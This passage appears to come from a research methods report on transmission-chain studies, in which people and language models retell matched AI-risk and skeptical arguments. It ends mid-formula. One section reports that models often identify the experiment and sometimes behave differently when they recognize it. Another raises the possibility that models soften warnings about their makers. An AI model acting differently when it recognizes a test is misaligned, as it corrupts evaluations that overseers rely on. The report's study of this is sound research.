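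Acerbi's procedure fits the matched texts best because they are only five sentences long. A fixed reading time would give later participants more time per word as the text shrinks. Letting participants read at their own pace avoids this, and the software can record how long each person takes.

Most people need less than half a minute to read 55 words, and they may still remember nearly all of them if they start writing immediately. A five-minute delay filled with an unrelated task, such as arithmetic, makes the retelling depend more on memory. The researcher can choose the delay in a pilot study. If almost every unit is retained in the first step, the task is too easy to reveal a difference between the two sides.

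### Speech or writing

Graeber and colleagues used voice messages because people share much everyday information by speech, and because speaking leaves less time to plan than writing does. Moussaid and colleagues let each pair of participants hold an open conversation. This is closer to ordinary life, but the listener's questions affect what the speaker says, and the researchers had to transcribe the conversations and translate them from German before analysing them.

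People can also take away different things from hearing an argument than from reading it. The American Marketing Association's *Does Listening to the News vs. Reading It Change What We Remember?* describes a study in which people who listened to a news story understood it more superficially than people who read it, and their understanding favored the more emotionally arousing parts. If "humanity will likely lose control" is more arousing than "humanity will likely keep control", a spoken chain could preserve the risk conclusion better for that reason alone.

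Writing is the better choice for the main experiment because everyone at a given step receives exactly the words the previous person wrote. A smaller spoken version can show whether the results depend on writing. It could give participants a chance to rehearse alone before retelling a passage to the next person, as *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* did.

### Length limit

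People shorten texts without being told to. The voice messages that Graeber and colleagues collected averaged 114 words, about half the length of the originals. Even the longest tenth of the messages, which were about as long as the originals, mentioned reliability less than 30 percent of the time, so lack of room was not the main reason people left it out. The main experiment therefore doesn't need a length limit.

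A length limit is useful for studying headlines or short posts, but any loss could come from the lack of space or from repeated retelling. *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019) separated these two causes. Some online workers shortened abstracts of medical papers step by step, each working from the previous summary, while others cut the original abstract straight to the final length. Repeated summarizing made the summaries less accurate because errors accumulated.

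Suppose a 30-word version at the end of an AI chain has a retention of 0.40, while people who shorten the source text directly to 30 words achieve 0.60. The length limit then accounts for the fall from 1 to 0.60, and the chain accounts for the fall from 0.60 to 0.40.

### Stated audience

People write differently for a friend, a stranger and an examiner, so the instructions should name an audience. Acerbi asked participants to rewrite the story as if retelling it to a friend. Popovic and colleagues asked participants to write a message to another participant and told them that this person would see it. If participants are only told to "summarize the text", they may treat it as a school exercise.

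The instructions should also state what the friend knows, because retellers in the news experiments added more opinion when they felt more knowledgeable than their audience. "A friend who has not read the text" is enough for the main experiment. A second condition could describe the friend as someone who works in AI. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* also varied what participants knew about one another. Participants knew who in their group was autistic in only some of the chains.

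### Incentive

Moussaid and colleagues paid a flat 15 euros, and Acerbi paid £0.48 for about three minutes' work. Flat payment is simple, but participants who want to finish quickly may write only one sentence. If the final version is short, the researcher cannot tell whether people forgot the argument or did not bother to repeat it.

In Graeber and colleagues' main experiment, one reteller in ten could win a $20 bonus for accuracy, with a better chance if the retelling changed listeners' beliefs about as much as the original did. In another version, retellers earned the bonus if evaluators gave their message a high average score for accurately conveying the original's content and meaning. The loss of reliability was 73 percent under this scheme and 65 percent when the instructions explicitly mentioned reliability.

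The general accuracy bonus is the better model for an AI study because it gives people a reason to try without revealing which units matter. With a bonus for each surviving unit, participants would learn the scoring scheme and might start preserving every "probably", which people don't do in conversation. Even the general bonus probably makes retellings more faithful than everyday ones, so the measured losses are likely to underestimate everyday losses.

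Each participant should retell only one text, because words of certainty in one text can remind people to mention certainty in another. *The impact of insufficient sleep on the serial reproduction of information* had every participant retell six stories, which allows comparisons within the same person. But in the forecast experiment, participants were 10 percentage points more likely to pass on the reliability of one recording when their other recording contained words of certainty, an increase of nearly half. Having the same person retell both the cautious and the confident risk text would therefore not test either one fairly.

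### Chain length

Acerbi used chains of three people, which is common in this field. Moussaid and colleagues ran 15 chains, aiming for ten people in each. Coders listed 61 units of information from the conversations and tracked each from person to person. In a typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 units, 13 reached the second person and three reached the end, all distorted. Participants in that chain also introduced seven new units, two of which reached the end.

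Units were most likely to disappear at the first two positions. After that, the chance of losing a given unit stayed at about 0.2 per step, so a unit that survived the early losses had a chance of about 0.51 ($0.8^3$) of surviving three more steps and about 0.17 ($0.8^8$) of surviving eight more. Three people are enough to show the steepest losses, but a researcher looking for an attractor needs a chain long enough for versions to settle. Five steps are a reasonable compromise for a short text.

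The triclosan chains also show why the researcher should measure beliefs as well as units. Positive statements about the chemical disappeared faster than negative ones. On the fitted curves, the tenth speaker made about 11 percent as many positive statements as the first, and about 24 percent as many negative ones. The chains ended up discussing different things, such as breastfeeding or Greenpeace protests, but listeners' opinions still moved in the direction of the messages they heard. Two retellings of an AI risk argument could share no premises and still leave readers equally worried. To test for this, the researcher can have a separate group of people read either the source text or a final version, then estimate how likely its author thinks a loss of human control is.

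### One source or several

A person who hears about AI risk from two friends can recover a premise that one of them left out. *Social Transmission along Multiple Pathways Promotes Information Fidelity and Reduces Divisiveness* tested this with a long scientific article that people retold through networks of different shapes. Less information was lost when the text could reach people by more than one route. Participants in networks that had no contact with one another also agreed more about what the article contained.

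There is a simple reason to expect this. If each of two independent retellings keeps a unit with probability $r$, the chance that at least one of them has it is

$$1-(1-r)^2.$$

This is 0.91 for a premise with $r = 0.7$ but only 0.51 for a qualifier with $r = 0.3$, so about half of the readers still miss the qualifier even with a second source. The gain from a second source is smaller if the two retellers tend to drop the same units.

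Two versions also take longer to read than one, and the extra exposure could itself improve memory. Derex and colleagues describe a study that controlled for this by comparing people who learned twice from one person with people who learned once from each of two. Transmission was better with two sources. The main chains for AI risk arguments should use one source, so that researchers can tell which participant lost which part of the argument. An additional condition can give each participant two versions, with a control group that reads one version twice.

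### Retelling and sharing

Acerbi's experiments show that requiring everyone to retell the text, as in a standard chain, can change the results. In the first experiment, 1,080 people in Britain formed 360 three-person chains. Each chain started with a neutral story or with one that differed in a single negative, threatening or disgusting detail. In the second, another 1,200 people read the same stories and said whether they would share them online.

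| Detail added to the story | Retold better than the neutral story? | Shared more than the neutral story? |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Yes | Yes |
| Threatening | Yes | No |
| Disgusting | No | No |

AI risk arguments are about a threat, so they could survive retelling better than skeptical arguments even if people are no more willing to spread them. Acerbi's participants only reported whether they would pass a text on, and they said yes less than 30 percent of the time. In a chain study, researchers can ask participants the same question after the retelling, so that it does not influence what they write.

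A stronger test lets people choose whether to retell what they heard. Graeber, Noy and Roth (2026), in *Endogenous Transmission*, registered an experiment in which 300 people decide whether to record a message about a company's earnings. A similar experiment on AI risk arguments could show whether people are more willing to pass on the risk text or the skeptical one.

### Failing to understand, remember or mention

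When "probably" is missing from a retelling, the participant may have misunderstood it, forgotten it or remembered it without mentioning it. A researcher can separate these possibilities by asking the same question under different conditions. For Q1 in the risk text, the question is "How certain was the text that people will fail to give AI systems suitable goals?", and the answer options are the five levels of the certainty scale.

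- **Comprehension check.** Separate readers answer with the text still on the screen. Wrong answers show a failure to understand.
- **Prompted recall.** Retellers answer after they have submitted their retelling and can no longer see the text. If they do worse than the first group, people have forgotten the qualifier.
- **Judgment of importance.** Retellers then rate how much each point was worth telling their friend. A low rating for an omitted qualifier suggests that they left it out on purpose.

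Suppose 90 percent of the first group answer correctly, 80 percent of the retellers answer correctly, and 30 percent of the retellings contain the qualifier. About 10 percent of people failed to understand the qualifier, 10 percent forgot it, and 50 percent could remember it when asked but didn't mention it. Lucky guesses make the estimates for misunderstanding and forgetting too low. If people who don't know the answer guess at random among five options, a score of 80 percent means only about 75 percent knew it.

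The order of the tasks matters because questions can remind participants of the qualifiers. A comprehension check before the retelling might lead them to include qualifiers they would otherwise have left out. Likewise, recalling a qualifier when prompted doesn't show that a participant thought of it during the retelling. In the forecast experiment, most participants left out reliability, even though they gave passing it on a 68 percent chance of helping them win the bonus, close to the 71 percent they gave passing on level. Only the version with reminders showed that a well-timed prompt could get participants to include reliability. A chain study needs a similar group with reminders to distinguish deliberate omission from failure to think of the qualifier.

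At later steps, the researcher should score recall only for units in the version the participant read, because people can also restore lost units by inference or from prior knowledge.

### Measuring attitudes to AI

Moussaid and colleagues found that participants who considered triclosan more dangerous tended to amplify negative statements and filter out positive ones. The correlation was modest, at 0.25, and it used opinions reported after the experiment, when the conversations had shifted them by an average of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some participants may have reached their final view because of what they themselves said. A study of AI risk arguments should therefore measure participants' attitudes before the retelling starts.

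Asking participants directly about AI risk just before the task would reveal the study's topic, and worried participants might then try to look balanced. Moussaid and colleagues asked beforehand about chemicals in food and cosmetics in general, because almost nobody had heard of triclosan. People have heard of AI, so the researcher can ask how dangerous they consider AI, nuclear power, gene-edited crops and self-driving cars. The survey should take place about a week before the task, under a general title such as "Opinions about technology". The researcher can also use it to ask how familiar participants are with arguments about each technology.

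Even a disguised survey might affect the retellings. Graeber and colleagues asked only a random half of the retellers for their opinions before the recordings. The same split in an AI study would show whether answering the survey changes how people retell the texts.

### What goes wrong

Missing participants can cut a chain short. Moussaid and colleagues invited 12 people to each session to get chains of ten, but absences left five of the 15 chains shorter, one of them with only seven people. Researchers running online studies can recruit replacements, which keeps every chain at full length but gives them some control over which versions are passed on.

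That control is harmless when a participant has not retold anything, as when Acerbi replaced people who submitted empty texts or wrote that they could not read the story. It is more dangerous when the researcher judges the content. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* recruited 2,240 people and excluded 227 who failed an attention check and another 154 whose answers did not mention the action being studied. The second exclusion was sensible in a study of how people judge that action, but in a study of retention it would remove the worst losses and make arguments look more durable than they are. Even a retelling of the risk text as poor as "AI could take over" should go to the next participant.

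Graeber and colleagues excluded recordings below the fifth percentile of length, as announced in advance. A similar rule would not suit the late steps of a chain, where honest versions may be very short. Exclusions should depend on behavior, such as failing an attention check unrelated to the text. The researcher should publish the rules before collecting data, apply them before anyone reads the retelling for its content, and report how many people they removed on each side. Correcting a participant's spelling or finishing a broken sentence also counts as repair, because it makes the experimenter an extra reteller in the chain.

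*Norms emerge through iterated learning* avoided broken chains by giving each participant a random summary from the previous step, so no single dropout could stop the experiment. But several people may receive the same summary, in which case their retellings are not independent. The software has to record which version each person read so that the analysis can account for this.

Some participants will also get help from notes or machines. In *Cultural Transmission Promotes the Emergence of Statistical Properties That Support Language Learning*, an online study in which people reproduced sequences, nine of 146 participants (about 6 percent) admitted to using recording devices. Others may have used them without admitting it.

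Chatbots are a bigger threat to written retellings. Someone who pastes the risk text into a chatbot and submits its summary has put a language model into a human chain, and every later version inherits the result. Acerbi's study appeared in April 2022, before ChatGPT, so its exclusion rate is no guide to how often this happens now. Several precautions help:

- Show the text as an image and block copying and pasting.
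- Record typing times. A participant who typed 60 words in a few seconds did not compose them.
- Ask at the end whether the participant used a chatbot, and promise that the answer will not affect payment.
- Run some of the chains in a supervised room without phones.

None of these is enough alone, because a determined participant can photograph the screen and retype the chatbot's answer. The supervised chains are the most useful check. If online participants preserve many more units than supervised ones, outside help is a likely reason. The researcher should avoid excluding people just because their writing looks machine-made, since this would penalise fluent writers.

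People now commonly use chatbots when they pass on arguments, so a later experiment could openly allow them. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) used PsyNet, software that can run chains with hundreds of people and include AI participants.

### Consent and debriefing

The consent form can say that the study is about how people pass on arguments about technology, which is true and does not reveal that the researcher will compare risk arguments with skeptical ones. The form should also warn that some texts describe serious dangers. Participants should read it before the software assigns them a text. Otherwise, worried people might refuse the risk text more often, and the two groups would no longer be comparable.

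Participants also need to know that strangers will read what they write. They can leave at any time, but withdrawing a retelling that four others have already built on would destroy the chain, so the consent form should give the deadline for withdrawing a retelling. Voice messages need more care because a voice can identify someone.

Graeber and colleagues told participants at the end that others had heard recordings arguing for the opposite conclusions. A study of AI risk arguments should also show everyone both source texts. This matters most for people late in a chain, who may have read that "experts agree" or that a takeover will come "within ten years" when neither claim was in the source text. The debriefing should explain that earlier participants may have changed the argument and that the study compares the two sides, and it should offer a contact for questions.

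### A protocol for the matched pair

The procedure below uses the risk text and the skeptical text, with the two company texts as controls. The number of chains depends on the statistical analysis.

1. **Recruit.** Invite adults who speak English fluently, pay at least the local minimum wage for their time, and require a computer with a keyboard. Each person takes part once.
2. **Measure attitudes.** A week before the task, give a random half of the participants the survey on several technologies.
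3. **Assign.** After consent, randomly assign each participant to a text and to a step in a five-step chain. The first participant reads the source text and later ones read the previous retelling, without being told which step they are at.
4. **Read.** Participants read the text once at their own pace. The software records the time and does not let them go back.
5. **Wait.** They do arithmetic for five minutes.
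6. **Retell.** They then see this instruction, which is the same for every text:

> Imagine that a friend who has not read the text asks you what it was about. Write what you would tell your friend. Please work from memory. You can use your own words and write as much or as little as you like.

7. **Reward.** A separate group rates how accurately each retelling conveys the version that its writer read. Participants know in advance that a high rating can earn a small bonus.
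8. **Ask afterwards.** Participants answer the prompted recall questions, rate how much each point was worth telling, and say whether they would share the argument. The last question asks about notes and chatbots.
9. **Pass on.** The software applies the published exclusion rules and sends the retelling to the next participant with nothing corrected. It replaces anyone who drops out or breaks a rule, and it keeps the rejected text for a separate analysis.
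10. **Debrief.** Everyone sees both AI source texts and an explanation of the study.
11. **Test new readers.** People who took no part in the chains read either a source text or a final version. They report what its author concludes and how certain the author seems.

For a smaller set of first-step retellings, researchers can add a reminder to the instruction: "Remember to include both what the text claims and how certain it is." If the reminder restores the qualifiers in both AI texts, participants had probably understood and remembered them. If it restores them in only one, the comprehension and recall answers can show whether participants had trouble with the other text or chose to leave out its qualifiers.

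## Running retelling chains with language models

A language model can replace every participant in a chain, so nobody drops out. A program sends the model a text with an instruction to pass it on, puts the answer into a new request, and repeats this as often as the researcher wants. Chains of 100 steps are practical.

Researchers run such chains with two aims. One is to learn how models alter arguments, which matters because many people now read about AI risk in chatbot summaries. Models and instructions that resemble everyday use are enough for this. The other is to use models in place of people, because human chains are slow and expensive. This also requires evidence that models and people keep, lose and add the same things.

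### The first model chains

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave ChatGPT-3 the stories from five earlier experiments with people and ran five three-step chains for each. Like the earlier participants, the model kept negative, social and threat-related information better than other kinds. Warnings, such as that a running shoe could cause sprained ankles, outlasted neutral remarks about the product. If current models do the same, the risk text may survive better than the skeptical text simply because it describes a threat.

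ChatGPT's results resembled people's less closely at individual steps. People retelling a story about a married couple had at first kept more of the details that contradicted gender stereotypes, and the stereotypical details survived better only over the whole chain. ChatGPT kept more of the stereotypical details from the start. The instruction also encouraged omissions, since it called for a shorter story and included the words "if necessary you can omit some information". Most of the change came in the first step, so a single summary would have revealed much of the bias.

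Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran 50-step chains with six models and 20 texts, and proposed a way to measure attractors. They compared a property such as positivity at the end of each chain with its value in the source text, and fitted a straight line:

$$x_{\text{end}} = I + s\,x_{\text{start}}.$$

If the slope $s$ is between −1 and 1, the attractor is at $I/(1-s)$ and its strength is $1-s$. Differences between source texts remain unchanged at a strength of 0 and disappear at a strength of 1. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's sweetener chains, the gap in assertiveness between the five more cautious texts and the five more confident ones shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25, which implies a slope of about 0.08 and a strength of about 0.92.

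The strength depends on the chain's length. If each step closes a constant share $k$ of the distance to the attractor, the share remaining after $n$ steps is $s = (1-k)^n$, and the strength is $1-s$. A pull of 2.5 percent per step gives a strength of 0.92 after 100 steps but only 0.12 after five. A researcher comparing a five-step human chain with a 100-step model chain should therefore measure the strength of both at step five.

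Perez and colleagues found stronger attractors when the task left more freedom. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. The direction of change also varied by model. GPT-3.5's retellings grew shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini's grew longer. One-step tests could mislead, because a Mistral model produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B after one step but much more after nine.

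### One hundred retellings in a row

Ghafouri and Ferrara used the longest chains discussed here, with 100 steps each, and ran 100 chains for each text. At each step, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash received the previous version, described as information from an AI agent, with the instruction "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent." After the last step, they requested one more version, for a human reader.

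The first source text was a 195-word news article about library renovations containing 26 facts and other details, such as names, figures and hedges. On average, 8.8 of them survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain, but half of the hedges were gone after one step. The final versions had only about 50 words, but their similarity to the original on an embedding measure was still about 0.78 because they were about the same project. Measuring only similarity would have missed the loss of two-thirds of the details. The request for a human version restored almost none of them.

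The ten sweetener texts converged near 4.4 in assertiveness, ending within 0.60 points of one another, but the original texts differed in content as well as certainty. The most assertive one claimed that sweeteners had eliminated the need for sugar, and the most cautious one did not. Part of the fall in assertiveness could come from the retellings dropping this outlandish claim. The cautious and confident versions of the matched texts avoid this problem because they differ by only two words.

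A text about data privacy presented three perspectives, each as a view that some people hold, and on average fewer than one of these attributed perspectives survived. The final versions more often offered a framework for understanding the issue, and the share that acknowledged trade-offs fell from 100 to 59 percent. A model might similarly turn "Some experts argue" in the matched texts into a list of factors that determine humanity's future.

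Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested whether arguments survive differently when they compete in the same text. The model relayed four arguments about allowing apartment buildings in residential neighborhoods, or four about hosting a controversial speaker on campus. Each set had one strong and one weak argument on each side. When all four shared a text, 25 percent of the strong arguments' key terms survived, compared with 14 percent of the weak arguments'. When the model relayed each argument alone, the gap was only 4 points for housing and slightly reversed for the speaker. Sharing a text lowered survival by 15 points for the weak arguments and 3 points for the strong ones, but with only eight arguments this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Arguments for and against the proposals survived about equally well.

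The scoring method makes the result less certain. A program looked for eight terms per argument, and some of the terms overlap. The label "neighborhood character" contains two of the terms for that strong argument and scores 0.25, while "democratic process" contains only one of the terms for the competing weak argument and scores 0.125. The strong argument would therefore score higher even in a retelling that only named the two arguments and kept no reason for either. A study of AI arguments could put the risk text and the skeptical text in one passage, but it should score their premises and links as well as their vocabulary.

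Emotional content changed most at the last step, when the model was asked for a human version. Social media posts that expressed anxiety about a new job were still recognizably anxious in 96 percent of chains after 100 steps. After the request for a human version, only 27 percent were still anxious, and most of the others had become hopeful. An AI-to-AI chain might preserve the alarm in a risk argument that a chatbot would remove when addressing a user.

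For each kind of text, about 200 people then read either originals or final versions. Readers of the final library article answered 42 percent of factual questions correctly, compared with 81 percent for the original. Almost none of them could name the councilman who voted against the project, which suggests that his name had been dropped from the text. Yet people rated both the cautious and the assertive sweetener texts as more credible after relaying. Readers of the relayed campus debate rated it as much less balanced than readers of the original did (4.46 against 6.46 on a seven-point scale) and gave more weight to safety, but their support for hosting the speaker hardly differed.

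These results come from one model, one relay instruction and a handful of source texts. Ghafouri and Ferrara did not run human chains with the same material, so their results suit the first aim better than the second.

### When models recognize the experiment

Language models' training data includes descriptions of the telephone game, so they may produce the distortions they associate with it. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audits 576 simulations in which language models play members of a group or society. One of its six criteria is that the models should not be able to identify what the experiment is testing. Given the instructions from these simulations, six recent models correctly identified the experiment in 65.2 percent of cases. The figure was about 73 percent for simulations of how information and misinformation spread, the category closest to retelling. Older models identified 50.8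 percent in a pilot review, but that review covered different papers, so the comparison is only weak evidence that newer models recognize experiments more often.

Models sometimes behave differently when they recognize an experiment. In one reproduction, the auditors hid the cues to a theory about friends and enemies, and the share of outcomes that fitted the theory fell by 26 percentage points. This is a serious problem when models stand in for people, who would rarely know the theory. It matters less when studying how models summarize, if the request looks like one an ordinary user would make.

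Instructions can also change the result directly. The auditors reproduced a rumor experiment in which each model had to pass on a message "as accurately as possible", using 20 texts, 15 steps and 100 chains per condition. When they removed the accuracy instruction, similarity to the source text fell faster. They also told models to be as inaccurate as possible, and reported no statistically significant difference between these chains and those without an accuracy instruction (p = 0.079).

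That does not show that the two conditions were equal. The estimated difference was 0.044, with a 95 percent interval from roughly −0.005 to 0.093, so the data are consistent with no difference but also with a sizable one. To support a claim of equality, researchers must decide in advance what range of differences is too small to matter, then show that the whole interval lies within it. The chains also used GPT-3.5, which is far older than the models given the recognition test. The effect of removing the accuracy instruction may differ for current models.

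### Comparisons with human retellings

Asking for accuracy had a different effect in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), which checked whether 4,900 summaries by ten models drew broader conclusions than the scientific texts they summarized. One paper reported that a diabetes drug had controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, and a model's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option". Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. This is compatible with the result of the rumor experiment, which measured similarity to the source, because a text can stay similar to its source while its conclusion becomes broader.

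Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with specialists, who had already summarized 100 of the medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the specialists' summaries. If 40 percent of the specialists' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, for example, those odds would put the models' figure at about 76 percent, which is less than twice as common. The specialists were writing for expert readers, while the models received a plain request for a summary, so the intended audience may explain some of the gap.

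None of these studies gave people and models the same argument with the same instructions. The matched texts would allow such a test, which should compare other measures as well as average retention. In the invented results below, people and a model both retain 60 percent of the ten units.

| Units | Share kept by people | Share kept by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Four premises | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Two inferential links | 0.50 | 1.00 |
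| Two qualifiers | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| One attribution | 0.50 | 0 |
| One conclusion | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **All ten** | **0.60** | **0.60** |

This model would be a poor substitute for people in a study of lost qualifiers. A good substitute should also show the same gap between risk and skeptical texts as people do, and respond similarly to changes in the task. A model that always mentions how reliable a forecast is, or that mentions it no more often when reminded to, behaves unlike the participants in Graeber and colleagues' experiments. The retellings should also vary as people's do, which one model may not achieve because all its responses draw on the same training. If the model passes these tests on one set of arguments, the researcher should repeat the tests on new arguments before relying on it.

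People in the human protocol write from memory, whereas a model still has the text in its context as it writes. Adding a human condition in which the text stays on screen would show how much of the difference between human and model results comes from memory.

### Instructions and length

To study how models alter arguments, researchers should use instructions that users type, such as "Summarize this for me." They should test several wordings, since a result that depends on a single phrase is of little practical interest. To study models as substitutes for people, they should use the instruction from the human protocol. Neither kind of instruction should mention a chain, another agent or accuracy. Researchers can ask separate copies of the model what the request seems designed to test, and reword it if the answers identify the study's purpose.

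Like the human chains, the main model chains need no length limit. But the matched texts are 55 words long, already about as short as the final library articles, so a model may copy them almost unchanged. If this happens in a pilot, the researcher can place each argument inside a longer article.

That would also be a harder test of whether models pick out arguments. Elaraby and Litman compared summaries by eight open-weight models with human summaries. In legal opinions, where argument makes up only about 8 percent of the text, the best model covered 73 percent of the key content and the human summaries covered 98 percent. In scientific articles, where argument makes up about 74 percent of the text, the best model almost matched the human summaries. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. Because coverage also depended on where an argument appeared in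 the document, the risk and skeptical arguments should appear in the same place in the longer article.

### Fresh calls and access to the source

Each step needs a fresh call, which is a new request with no conversation history. A single long conversation would keep the source text in the model's context, so the model could copy from it at every step.

Deliberate access to earlier material is useful as a control. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had models learn simple games with hidden rules. In the basic chain, eight agents each played once and left the next a note of at most 300 characters. Let $R$ be the average score in that chain. Liu compared it with three alternatives:

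- $M$: one agent plays all eight times and remembers everything.
- $F$: eight agents play once each, and each receives the full record of earlier games.
- $C$: each agent receives only a 300-character note, but the writer of the note can read the full record.

The total loss then splits into three parts, which are the costs of changing agents, of compressing once and of compressing repeatedly:

$$M - R = (M - F) + (F - C) + (C - R).$$

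One model, gpt-6.1-sol, scored 4.24, 4.29, 3.47 and 1.65 out of 5 for $M$, $F$, $C$ and $R$ on the ten games where its loss was largest. Changing agents therefore didn't lower the score, while compressing once lowered it by 0.82 points and compressing repeatedly lowered it by a further 1.82. Over all 56 games the total loss was only 0.64 points, and letting the writer read the record recovered 0.39 of those points. Changing the instructions for the notes helped little. Liu contrasts these results with an earlier experiment in which chains of people learned other games about as well as individuals with unlimited attempts, but the two experiments can't be compared directly because the games differed.

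Researchers could give half of the chains in a retelling study the source text along with the previous version at every step. Each version these chains produce would have to be as long as the ordinary chains' version at that step. If these chains preserve many more units, the ordinary chains lose those units mainly because each model works from a retelling, rather than because it lacks space.

### Sampling settings, models and records

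Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 percent lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. But at 0, repeated chains from the same text are nearly identical, so each new one adds little information. The main chains should use the default setting, which is closer to what ordinary users get, and a smaller set can use 0 where the model allows it. Chat websites may not show the temperature, so it is better to call the model directly from a program.

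A study of how models alter arguments should include models from several developers and report each one separately. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, LLaMA 3.3 broadened the conclusions of up to 73 percent of medical abstracts, while three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original texts. An average of these results would not accurately describe LLaMA or Claude. Chains that switch between models are more realistic, but researchers should run single-model chains first to learn what each model does alone.

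Model versions are also part of the method. A developer can update a model without changing its public name, and Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to broaden conclusions more than older ones did. For every step, the software should save:

- the exact model version and the date;
- the full request, including any system prompt (general instructions that the model receives before the user's text);
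- the temperature, length cap and reasoning setting;
- the unedited answer, even if it is a refusal.

Risk and skeptical chains should run in mixed order. If all the risk chains ran in one week and all the skeptical chains in the next, a model update between them could look like a difference between risk and skeptical arguments. Models with downloadable weights are useful because the researcher can keep the file and rerun the study later on the same model.

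### Training on AI risk and on the model's maker

Developers train chatbots to handle some subjects in particular ways, and AI risk may be one of them. A company might train its model to present both sides of the debate, to avoid alarming users, or to take care with claims about the company itself. None of the chain studies above tested for this, but Perez and colleagues found that fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant, shifted some attractors and changed their strength.

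Such training is part of what the researcher wants to measure in a study of how models alter arguments, but it is a confound if the models are substitutes for people, who have had no such training. The company texts are a weak control for this because the model's maker is itself a company, so the argument about guilds on an invented island is safer.

One test compares the raw and assistant versions of the same open-weight model. Raw models only continue a text, so both versions need a few example retellings in the prompt. If the assistant version preserves less of the risk text than the raw version, assistant training in general could be the cause. Training specific to AI becomes a more likely explanation if the gap is much larger for the risk text than for the guild text.

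A second test varies the attribution. Suppose company A makes model A and company B makes model B. Each model retells the same argument twice, once with the opening "Researchers at company A argue as follows" and once with company B's name. Let $R_{AB}$ be model A's retention when the text names company B, and so on. The own-maker effect is

$$\frac{(R_{AA} - R_{AB}) + (R_{BB} - R_{BA})}{2}.$$

If the four values are $R_{AA} = 0.80$, $R_{AB} = 0.70$, $R_{BB} = 0.75$ and $R_{BA} = 0.73$, the effect is 0.06. The formula cancels out any general difference between the two models and any tendency they share to treat one company's name differently. The effect is worth calculating for both sides of the argument, since a model could preserve its maker's reassurances while softening its maker's warnings. The same comparison works for net strengthening and for additions such as "this is a debated topic".

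*The PIMMUR Principles* suggests using a model trained only on historical texts, such as Talkie-13B, as another kind of control. Its training data should contain nothing about modern experiments, and would not include the AI risk debate either. But such a model might understand little of the risk text, which could explain poor retention.

### Chains of people and models

Real chains often mix people and language models, as when a journalist writes an article based on a chatbot's summary of a report and a reader tells a friend about the article. Ghafouri and Ferrara leave such chains to future work, and ask whether human retellers would restore variety or speed up convergence.

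A simple design uses four kinds of five-step chain: people only, a model only, a model at the first step followed by people, and a model at the third step with people at the others. Participants should not be told whether a person or a model wrote the version they read, except in a separate condition that tests whether knowing the source changes how they treat a chatbot's text. People should score at least a sample of the retellings from each kind of chain, since LLM judges may favor machine-written text.

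To isolate the model's effect, the researcher can give the same human retelling to a new person and a model, then give each version to a different person to retell. Suppose the new person keeps 70 percent of the units and the model keeps 90 percent. The next readers then keep 80 percent of the person's version but only 60 percent of the model's, perhaps because it is denser. The final retelling contains 56 percent of the units in the human chain and 54 percent in the chain with the model. Someone who scored only the model's step would conclude that it made the chain more faithful, although slightly less of the argument reached the final retelling.

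## Sample size and statistical analysis

Five retellings from a chain of five people carry less information than five retellings by people who each read the source text. In a chain, one early omission usually lowers the score of every later version, so counting every retelling as separate evidence makes the results look more precise than they are. Winter and Grice (2021), in *Independence and generalizability in linguistics*, give the example of 28 measurements taken from four people, where the sample size for conclusions about people in general is four.

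### How much information a chain contains

The within-chain correlation, $\rho$, measures how much more alike two retellings from the same chain are than two from different chains. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if they always get the same score. Suppose each score has variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of retellings in a chain of $m$ steps has correlation $\rho$. The variance of the chain's average is then

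$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,[1 + (m-1)\rho].$$

If the retellings were independent, the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. The part in brackets, which statisticians call the design effect, is the factor by which the correlation inflates that variance. With five steps per chain and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is $1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 3$. Sixty chains, with 300 retellings in total, therefore provide about as much information about average retention as 100 independent retellings.

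A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* estimated 0.502 from an earlier chain study. It also tested a model in which neighboring steps resemble each other more than distant ones, with a correlation of 0.767 between neighbors, but this model did not fit significantly better. In a five-step chain, that pattern would raise the design effect to about 3.4 and reduce the 300 retellings to the equivalent of 87 independent ones.

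The same correlation makes estimates of the change between two steps more precise, because each chain is compared with itself. The variance of the difference between two steps is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, so at a correlation of 0.5 it is half what it would be if the retellings were independent.

The earlier study had 72 participants in nine chains, three for each of its three types of chain. It found that information faded fastest when autistic and non-autistic people alternated. The new study had 311 participants in 54 chains and found no such difference. The researchers suggest that their more varied participants may explain this, but the earlier result may also have been due to chance, since one poor early retelling can lower the scores in a third of the data for its type of chain. The original analysis treated participants as independent. When the researchers reanalyzed the old data by chain,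 the effect remained, so analyzing the data correctly could not make up for having so few chains.

### Why one text cannot represent a side

Running more chains does not make up for having only one text per side. If the skeptical text survives better than the risk text over 100 chains each, that is good evidence only about those two texts. A single unusual text can mislead researchers, just as a single unusual speaker can in an example Winter and Grice give with invented counts. Six speakers together produce 90 active sentences and 60 passive ones. The pooled difference is statistically significant (p = 0.02), yet only one of the six uses more active sentences than passive ones.

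Let texts on the same side differ in their true average retention at step five with a standard deviation of 0.10, and let chains from the same text differ with a standard deviation of 0.20. With $T$ texts per side and $C$ chains per text, the variance of one side's average is

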